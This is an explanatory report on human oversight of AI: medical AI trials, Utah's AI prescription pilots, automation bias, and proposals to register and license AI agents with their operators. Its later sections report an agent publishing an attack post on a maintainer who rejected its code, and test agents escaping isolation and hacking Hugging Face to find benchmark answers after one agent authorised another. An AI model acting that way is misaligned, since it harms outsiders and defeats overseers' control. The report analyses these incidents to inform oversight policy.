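In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American doctors to work through written cases and gave half the doctors access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so it also outscored the doctors who used it. Part of the difference may be because the researchers had refined their instructions to the model, while the doctors had no training in writing such instructions.

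Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had found similar results in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which pooled more than 100 other experiments covering many kinds of task. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If the better one averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average about 78.

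The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI improved people's performance on tasks where they were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If the pattern still holds, the person will now be the weaker partner in many more tasks.

A simple calculation shows why reviewing a good system is hard. A doctor who reviews an AI's answers improves the result only by correcting more wrong answers than he or she spoils right ones. Suppose the doctor catches and corrects half of the AI's mistakes:

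| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes the doctor corrects in 1,000 cases | Share of right answers the doctor can spoil before the review does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 21% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a doctor who wrongly changes one in a hundred of its correct answers lowers overall accuracy. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and in medicine some do more harm than others. The doctor's review may still be worth having, because stopping one fatal prescription can justify many needless changes.

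### Automation bias

Doctors can also accept an AI's answer without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

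A doctor who accepts nearly everything the AI suggests adds little safety. The problem may well get worse as AI improves, because someone who has approved 500 good answers in a row will find it hard to check the next one carefully. If the AI makes few mistakes during the test, an average score will not reveal this habit, so the examiner has to plant some mistakes, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in these devices, together with the Canadian and British regulators. Under one of them, developers should focus on the performance of the "Human-AI team" where a person is involved, instead of the model in isolation. The principles are non-binding guidance and don't require a test of each hospital's own staff, so a developer could follow this one by testing a representative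 group of doctors. Such a test would be closer to the trial with ordinary pilots that might have revealed the danger of MCAS than to a dog team's exam.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI system together with the radiologists who used it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual procedure.

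In the other group, the AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

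The procedure reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is about what one would expect if a tenth of the women scored 10, because a hundred women would then need 110 readings (90 + 2 × 10) instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

The trial mainly compared how many interval cancers each group had. Doctors diagnose these cancers between a normal screening result and the next screening, so they include cancers that the radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is about 82 women against 93. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so AusDoc's headline claims too much. The trial was meant to test whether the new procedure was at least about as safe as the old one, and it was.

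There is better evidence that AI improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. Sensitivity was 80.5% for radiologists with AI and 73.8% for those without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of healthy women who correctly get a normal result, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

This team probably did better than the Oxford participants for two reasons. Trained staff take a mammogram in a standard way, so the AI's input doesn't depend on what a patient thinks to mention. The AI and the radiologists also had fixed jobs. The AI chose how many radiologists would read each mammogram, and the radiologists decided whom to call back. The result already includes any automation bias among those radiologists.

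The MASAI trial had no group in which the AI read the mammograms alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved the AI's result or made it worse. A hospital that copies the whole procedure can expect similar results, but the trial never tested the same software without the last human reader.

### Utah lets AI write prescriptions

Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe with less and less human review. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product in practice. Two of its pilots let software issue prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed professional.

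The older pilot, with Doctronic, went live in January 2026 and covers about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It may not renew controlled substances or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can ask a Doctronic doctor to review it.

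The newer pilot, with Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026 and goes further by letting the AI issue initial prescriptions. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI then chooses a treatment, which must come from a list of approved options, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and treatments applied to the skin.

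Both pilots reduce supervision in three stages:

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

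Staged approval improves on a one-off exam by testing the AI on real patients while a doctor can still stop a mistake. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, called the first hundred patients "really critically important", on top of the more than 10,000 cases the company had already tested.

A hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that it makes none with the first hundred (0.995¹⁰⁰). Over 600 patients, the chance of seeing none falls to 5%. Most of the evidence about rare mistakes will therefore come from the second stage, when a doctor reviews the AI's decisions only after patients have their medicine.

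The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If that rate continues, up to 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage will receive a treatment the reviewing doctor would not have chosen. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, since dermatologists also disagree with each other and most mistakes would be easy to reverse. The same rate would be much more worrying for heart medicine.

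Checking only a sample of renewals catches even fewer mistakes. Suppose Doctronic's AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five contain a serious mistake. Doctors who check a random 10% have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five, and doctors who check 5% have a 23% chance. A sample can show that the AI has become much worse, but it protects very few individual patients.

### Who holds the permission and who pays

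The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives permission for the acne pilot to Magic Health and its subsidiary, which jointly do business as Nolla Health. The permission covers only the service in the company's proposal, and all parties must approve any change to the proposal in writing. Doctronic has a similar permission, which it may not transfer without the state's consent.

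Utah's approach is close to a joint licence, because each permission covers one company running one AI service. Each company both develops and operates its service, which leaves less room for developer and operator to blame each other. But neither permission depends on particular doctors staying in the job, so Nolla could replace all its reviewing doctors and keep its permission.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, also commits the state not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The doctor on one of these renewals may have contributed little more than a name, whereas a dog handler has to be ready to defend the team's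 work in court.

Patients can still sue. Both companies are "fully responsible" for monitoring and running their services, and the state endorses neither product. Nolla had to submit its terms of service to the state before launch, and it may not use them to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

The state had apparently learned from the older pilot. Months after Doctronic's launch, officials found that the company's public terms denied any liability for medical malpractice and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. Even if a court might have ignored such terms, they might have deterred injured patients who read them from suing.

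Nolla's pilot will end on 5 October 2027, and a change in the law could end it sooner. Doctronic's permission lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. Either Doctronic or the state may end it at any time for any reason, and it also ends if the company breaks its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the breach. Once the permission ends, the ordinary rules on practising medicine without a licence apply again.

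Doctronic's agreement lists what the company has to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. Unlike the explosives-dog standard, which has a 90% pass mark, it doesn't say what score would end the pilot or allow the next stage. Officials therefore have to judge whether the results are good enough. This lets them consider how serious each mistake was, but it also means that outsiders can't check whether the AI has passed.

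The stages are based on the number of patients, not the software version. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and training on patients' results, but it does not require doctors to resume approving every renewal after an update. The system used for the 2,000th patient could therefore differ from the one whose results with the first 1,250 justified less oversight.

### What the renewal pilot has found

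In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors supported the renewal in 97% of cases.

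For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor accepted 655 of them and the second accepted about 43 more, leaving about 22 that neither accepted. The AI declined to renew the other 280. Doctors agreed with it in about 193 of those cases and thought it "overly cautious" in the remaining 87.

The 91% is more informative than the 97%, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first doubted, which could only raise the score. If the second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first accepted, he or she might have objected to some.

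Even the 91% may be too high. The doctors worked for Doctronic and were reviewing the AI's interactions, so automation bias could have made them agree with it more often. In a better test, the doctor would decide without knowing what the AI had recommended. The doctors also relied on information the AI had gathered. If it didn't ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgot to mention one, a doctor reading the file might never know.

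Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the AI had needlessly turned away. It would also make the published agreement rate less relevant, because doctors measured it on the more cautious version.

About three months after the launch, the state reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. When doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page also mentions an outside test that found possible weaknesses when users deliberately try to manipulate the system. The office did not yet have strong evidence that the pilot benefits patients, and has since started an independent review of the results. Seven months into the pilot, doctors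 were still approving every renewal.

### The medical board's objections

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The signers complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every prescription renewal requires a clinical decision. A patient who keeps renewing without a proper assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

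Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical specialists reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it failed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer about the first stage, but the board was also worried about the AI renewing prescriptions on its own, and having doctors approve first-stage renewals will not protect patients in the third stage.

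Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board. It warned that busy doctors could approve the AI's decisions without checking them, and that patients might struggle to find out who was responsible for a mistake. It wanted medical boards to require records of when doctors reject or override an AI's output. Such records would be useful but hard to interpret, since a doctor who never overrides the AI may be inattentive or may be supervising a very good system. Planting mistakes in the AI's output to see whether the doctor catches them would help distinguish the two. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, also wrote to the board in June to express concern and ask for strong safeguards.

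In its May memorandum, the state accepted some of the criticism. Officials acknowledged that a patient's full medical record, with test results and doctors' notes, can support a better decision than the list of dispensed drugs that Doctronic's AI checks, and that this matters most for chronic diseases, which the pilot treats. But they did not want to require access to the record, because many patients have no regular doctor (about 22% of Utah adults, by one estimate). They recommended that the AI encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient refuses both.

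Their strongest argument was that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal too. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve renewals after only a brief look, and pharmacists in Utah can already give a 30-day emergency refill without a doctor's permission. The right comparison is with the care patients would otherwise receive, and some would get no renewal.

The memorandum also shows what the review before launch had missed. Specialists had already removed several risky drugs from the list, but members of the medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about others. In the memorandum, officials proposed dropping flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and having the AI ask about signs of bleeding before it renews a blood thinner. They defended the list partly by saying that it left out drugs requiring routine laboratory tests, yet they wanted recent test results for several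 drugs still on it. These changes support the board's complaint that officials should have consulted it earlier.

The state has since set up a working group with the board. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members had helped develop the acne pilot.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's software might be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

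### Which people to test with the AI

When a doctor is no longer involved, the AI still depends on the patient for photos and answers. The Oxford trial suggests that a model's accuracy can fall by more than half when it works through a patient. Regulators should therefore keep testing these systems with real patients even after doctors stop approving each prescription.

The case for testing the AI together with its doctors is strong in the first stage, when a doctor decides what each patient gets. It is much weaker in the third stage, when a doctor reads a few prescriptions at the end of the week and cannot affect the rest. At that point, the AI's own error rate predicts what the next patient will receive much better than the doctor's skill does, and the regulator can measure that error rate on thousands of cases.

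If the AI does better alone than with a doctor, testing them together once is useful for finding out which part of the review causes the harm. But a certificate that then required them to keep working together would preserve the worse arrangement. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that AI alone will do better more often as it improves, unless someone redesigns the doctor's job, as happened for radiologists in the Swedish trial.

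At the joinery firm, the office manager instructs the purchasing agent and approves its larger orders, so an examiner should test the agent with her present. She doesn't approve smaller orders, such as the one for the brackets, so for those the examiner would learn just as much by testing the agent alone under the firm's real instructions.

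## Software agents in 2026: supervision and finding the operator

Patients in Utah's prescription pilots can find out which company runs the AI, because the state's permission names it. People harmed online by a software agent often lack that information. In two incidents in 2026, the victims could see what an agent had done to them but not who was running it.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

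Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an account called "crabby-rathbun" submitted a small change to make the code faster. The software developer Willison (2026) thought the change was clearly AI-generated. The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires human involvement in new code and he had written up the task as practice for beginners.

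The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh, and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. Shambaugh describes the incident in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The attack combined research about him with obvious factual errors, and about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the article.

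Nobody claimed the agent at first. Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" because its account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, did not lead him to a person. Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the episode a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

By the operator's account, they hardly supervised the agent. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the blog post caused an outcry, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but left it running. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some lines had appeared.

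Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Outsiders can't check these personal estimates because they can see only the agent's public activity.

The operator could have prevented the attack by requiring approval for each blog post, or limited the damage by shutting the agent down the same day. The AI companies were less able to notice a problem because the operator switched between models from several providers, so no company saw everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh could only reject the code and, once the operator had come forward, ask for a shutdown. The account then became inactive on GitHub.

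If GitHub had admitted only agents with a joint licence, Shambaugh could have complained to a known operator on the first day. A licence that named the model would also have lapsed whenever the operator switched to another model. But an exam might well have missed the danger, because the operator would probably have supervised the agent more carefully in front of an examiner, and the agent could have rewritten its personality file afterwards. A licence would also have made no difference on a website that didn't ask for one.

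### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out within hours what had happened, but it still could not tell which model had powered the agents or who was running them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

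The agents were OpenAI's. In a statement five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that it had been testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. A research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. The break-in did not improve their scores.

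The two companies' accounts show how long each of them had only part of the story:

| Date in 2026 | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Nothing | One team had seen an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Nothing | Security staff were dealing with an outage that agents had caused, but did not understand its wider significance |
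| 16 July | An unknown party's agents had broken in | It had not linked the break-in to its own tests |
| 19 July | The same | A security alert had revealed suspicious activity by its agents |
| 20 July | The same | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | It announced its responsibility |

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

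SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) compares OpenAI to the owner of a dog that bites someone, who can't avoid responsibility by saying the dog has never bitten before. OpenAI would have had trouble using this excuse anyway, because one of its teams had seen warning signs in May, and that knowledge could count against it under a rule like scienter.

The agents' messages to one another also show that supervision can fail when no human is present, if an agent accepts another agent's permission in place of a supervisor's. One agent hesitated because it judged that Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents saw similar messages and took no part.

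After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. Testing the model in only one of these settings would therefore have given a very misleading picture of its behavior in the other. This is a strong reason to approve an agent together with its setup, but it does not show that the approval has to name a particular person.

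A licence required only before sale would not have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. A joint licence for internal use might have exposed the missing monitoring, because an examiner could have asked who was watching the tests and who had the authority to stop them.

The licence would not have helped Hugging Face identify the intruder, however, because an agent that breaks in with other people's credentials does not present its own. Hugging Face learned whose agents they were because OpenAI investigated and came forward, as Rathbun's operator did, but a less honest operator might have said nothing.

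According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was confident that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### How closely people watch their agents

Rathbun's operator may have been unusually careless, but ordinary users also stop checking each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so in over 40%.

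Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving actions one by one to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but frequent interruptions do not prove that someone is watching for danger. People interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who no longer approve each step also have fewer other ways to redirect the agent, so they would probably interrupt more even if they paid no more attention than before.

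Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 67% for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest, presumably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications and had no way to tell whether a person checked the work later.

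More recent figures are less reassuring about human approval. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. To measure carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

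Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. If a human had also checked every command, the two would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more than the software alone.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People protecting their own files would probably do better, but they would have to do far better to match the checker. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

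An examiner who planted a bad order among the first ten at the joinery firm would probably overrate the office manager. Planting several bad orders, including some after she had approved 50 good ones, would be better. The firm might also ask her to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission, which suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about one more step.

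Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make their supervisors worse at supervising. A user has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan and judge the safety of each step, while the agent produces information faster than anyone can read it. Tired users start approving requests without thinking. Over time, they also lose skills, because the agent does the work that kept them in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails.

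Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues review concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation. It is good evidence that people rely too much on machines, but weaker evidence about how quickly the supervisor of an AI agent loses skill. The paid testers' results support the argument about tired users.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and clearer displays. They want employers to teach staff to recognise fatigue, to preserve staff skills, and to rotate supervisors before their attention fades. Rotation would be awkward under a joint licence that named one supervisor. If the office manager handed over to a colleague every two hours, the licence would have to name both, and an examiner would have to test each with the agent.

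### What the rules ask of operators

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system to assign suitable people to oversee it. As SecureWorld explains, they need competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, the system's design must let them understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, override its output and stop it safely. They also have to stay aware of automation bias.

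These duties resemble what dog-team examiners expect of a handler, but Article 26 does not require a joint exam. The deployer decides whether its supervisor is competent. A company could appoint an experienced employee with a good training record without anyone outside the company having checked whether that person notices the system's mistakes.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties along with other high-risk rules. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

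The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made this change, attributes it to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. The regulation also weakened a separate duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. The EU considered the stricter duty too burdensome, particularly for small companies.

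Article 26 would probably not apply to the joinery firm's purchasing agent even after 2027, because ordering brackets is not a high-risk use. It would be even less likely to cover Rathbun's operator, because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer.

Singapore's framework covers a wider range of agents but is voluntary. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It states that nobody can continuously watch every agent, and recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends that organisations regularly audit their supervisors, for example by monitoring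 how often they override the agent and how long they take to respond. Response time matters because, if the office manager approves every order within a second, she is probably not reading them.

Such an audit comes closer to testing the pair than anything in Article 26, because it measures how the supervisor works with the agent. But the company audits its own staff, and its override figures would be as hard to interpret as those of doctors reviewing prescriptions.

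In the United States, NIST has approached the problem through technical standards. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a proposed project to help organisations identify their AI agents, control what each one can access and link its actions to whoever authorised them. Such standards would not by themselves require operators to register.

"Human control" can mean different things, so rules that simply require it are vague. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares nearly 700 discussions from two online forums in early 2026. On the forum for OpenClaw users, control mainly meant permissions, limits and preventing failures. On the forum for Moltbook, a social network where agents post, people were more concerned with trust and with who is responsible for what an agent writes. Rathbun's operator had some control in the OpenClaw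 sense, having put the agent on a separate virtual machine to protect the operator's personal data, but this did nothing to protect Shambaugh.

### How an identifier leads to the operator

An agent identifier could have given Shambaugh the link he was missing. It would be a number or code that an agent presents whenever it deals with someone else, and a register would connect it to the operator. At the joinery firm, it could work like this:

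1. The firm proves its identity to the registrar and registers its purchasing agent.
2. The agent's software creates two matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the registrar.
3. When the agent places an order, it attaches its identifier and uses the private key to add a digital signature.
4. The supplier checks the signature with the public key. A match shows that the order came from software holding the private key and that nobody has altered it since.
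5. The supplier keeps the signed order. If something goes wrong, it gives the registrar the order and the identifier, and the registrar looks up the firm.

China's system for linking agents to verified people works in much the same way. The British register of explosives-dog teams is similar and uses licence and microchip numbers.

The identifier should belong to the agent as a whole, not to the model inside it. If each AI company issued its own identifier and an operator switched between companies, as Rathbun's did, each company would hold only part of the agent's record. Anthropic also cannot reliably tell which requests from customers' software belong to the same agent session. The operator connects the models to the accounts and tools, so it makes sense for the operator to register.

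A signature shows which key signed an action, but not who decided on it. If a thief copies the joinery firm's private key and places orders with it, anyone who checks the register will trace those orders to the firm. An operator can also register through a shell company with no identifiable person behind it. The registrar would therefore need to verify that a real person is responsible for each registration and let operators cancel stolen keys quickly.

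An agent can also avoid the system by not signing, or by pretending to be a human visitor. Websites could refuse unsigned actions from agents, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. Identifiers are therefore more useful against careless operators than criminal ones. If GitHub had demanded registration, Rathbun's operator might have registered or might have decided that the experiment wasn't worth the trouble, and either would have been better for Shambaugh.

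Better identifiers would probably not have shortened the Hugging Face investigation much. The longer delay came before OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, and it then took only a day to link the activity to the break-in. A register of companies that test agents for hacking could have helped by giving Hugging Face emergency contacts to call. If each company had to check its own tests after such a call, OpenAI might have found the link on 16 July or earlier.

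### The objections from privacy and anonymity

Shambaugh found clues to where Rathbun's operator lived and what sort of person they were, but did not publish them because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. With a public register, everyone angry about the attack could have looked up the operator's name. Operators would then risk harassment whenever their agent misbehaved or someone falsely claimed it had.

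Some people also have good reasons to act anonymously. An employee might use an agent to publish evidence of wrongdoing at work, and a dissident might use one to criticise the government. Many programmers contribute to shared software under pseudonyms. If they all had to register before an agent could post for them, some would keep quiet.

A permanent identifier would also make people easier to track. Suppose a woman uses the same agent to order medicine, look for a divorce lawyer and apply for jobs. If the owners of the three websites compare records, they can tell that the same person used all three sites, even if none of them knows her name. The register would also attract hackers and curious officials.

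Car number plates offer a partial model. Anyone can write down the number after an accident, but the authorities keep the owner's name and release it only for certain purposes. A registrar for agents could do the same and require a court order before naming an operator. To prevent tracking, it could give the agent a different identifier for each website, so that only the registrar could link the identifiers.

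Having a registrar hold the operator's name and release it only on a judge's order would protect the operator from an angry crowd, but not from the registrar or a government that controls it. A whistleblower in a country with independent courts might accept that risk, but a dissident in a country without them would be foolish to do so. Victims would also wait longer for justice. Shambaugh would have had to persuade a judge before he learned the operator's name, though the registrar could have forwarded a complaint immediately.

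The objections to requiring registration are weakest when an agent spends money or changes somebody else's records, since the other party usually needs to know whom to hold responsible. They are much stronger when an agent only publishes opinions. A reasonable compromise would require registration for purchases and changes to other people's systems, but let each website decide whether to accept posts from unregistered agents. Matplotlib's volunteers could then refuse such posts, while a forum for political dissidents could allow them.

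### A register does not need an exam

A register would have helped Shambaugh even if nobody had tested the agent or its operator. He needed someone who could take the post down, stop the agent, and answer for any damage to his reputation. An exam might have made the attack less likely, but without a record of who ran the agent, he would still have had nobody to contact afterward.

Registration is also much cheaper than testing each agent with its operator. The XL Bully scheme was meant to prevent attacks, so leaving out individual assessments was a serious weakness, but a verified name and a working address are enough to find an operator. The register entry can also stay valid when the operator changes models.

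A government could therefore require operators to register long before it knows how to examine them. It would still have to enforce the requirement and protect the operators' names. But it could tell a supplier whose agent placed an order without first judging whether the operator is a good supervisor, just as the police can trace a car from its number plate without knowing how well the owner drives.

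## Proposals to license AI agents with their operators

A register lets victims find out whose agent harmed them, but it doesn't stop a careless person from running an agent. Several proposals would require people to qualify first. Most would check or train the operator, and very few would test the operator and the agent together.

### Handlers instead of users

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that people who work with opaque AI systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers rather than users. A dog handler can't see why the dog acts as it does, but learns through long experience with it when it is about to misbehave. Wood thinks soldiers can come to know an AI system in the same way, and that this familiarity matters more than an explanation of how the system works.

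The handler would join while the system was still in training, observe its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide when it was safe to "take off the leash" and would be responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have some say in any retraining. Buying a finished system would not be enough, just as a stranger can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey.

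Wood calls this account a sketch and does not propose a licence. Its weakest part is its reliance on the handler's intuition. Wood concedes that people who know their pets well are not always good at predicting them. In the church experiment, experienced handlers repeatedly reported alerts in empty rooms, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. Familiarity may help a supervisor understand an agent but also make them slower to doubt it. An examiner would have to test for that slowness, because counting hours of experience would not reveal it.

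Handlers can also become too attached to their robots. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who brought a broken robot to the repair shop in tears and asked whether anyone could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood proposes pairing the handler with the software, so that the unit is still willing to lose the machine that carries it.

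### Licences for the person

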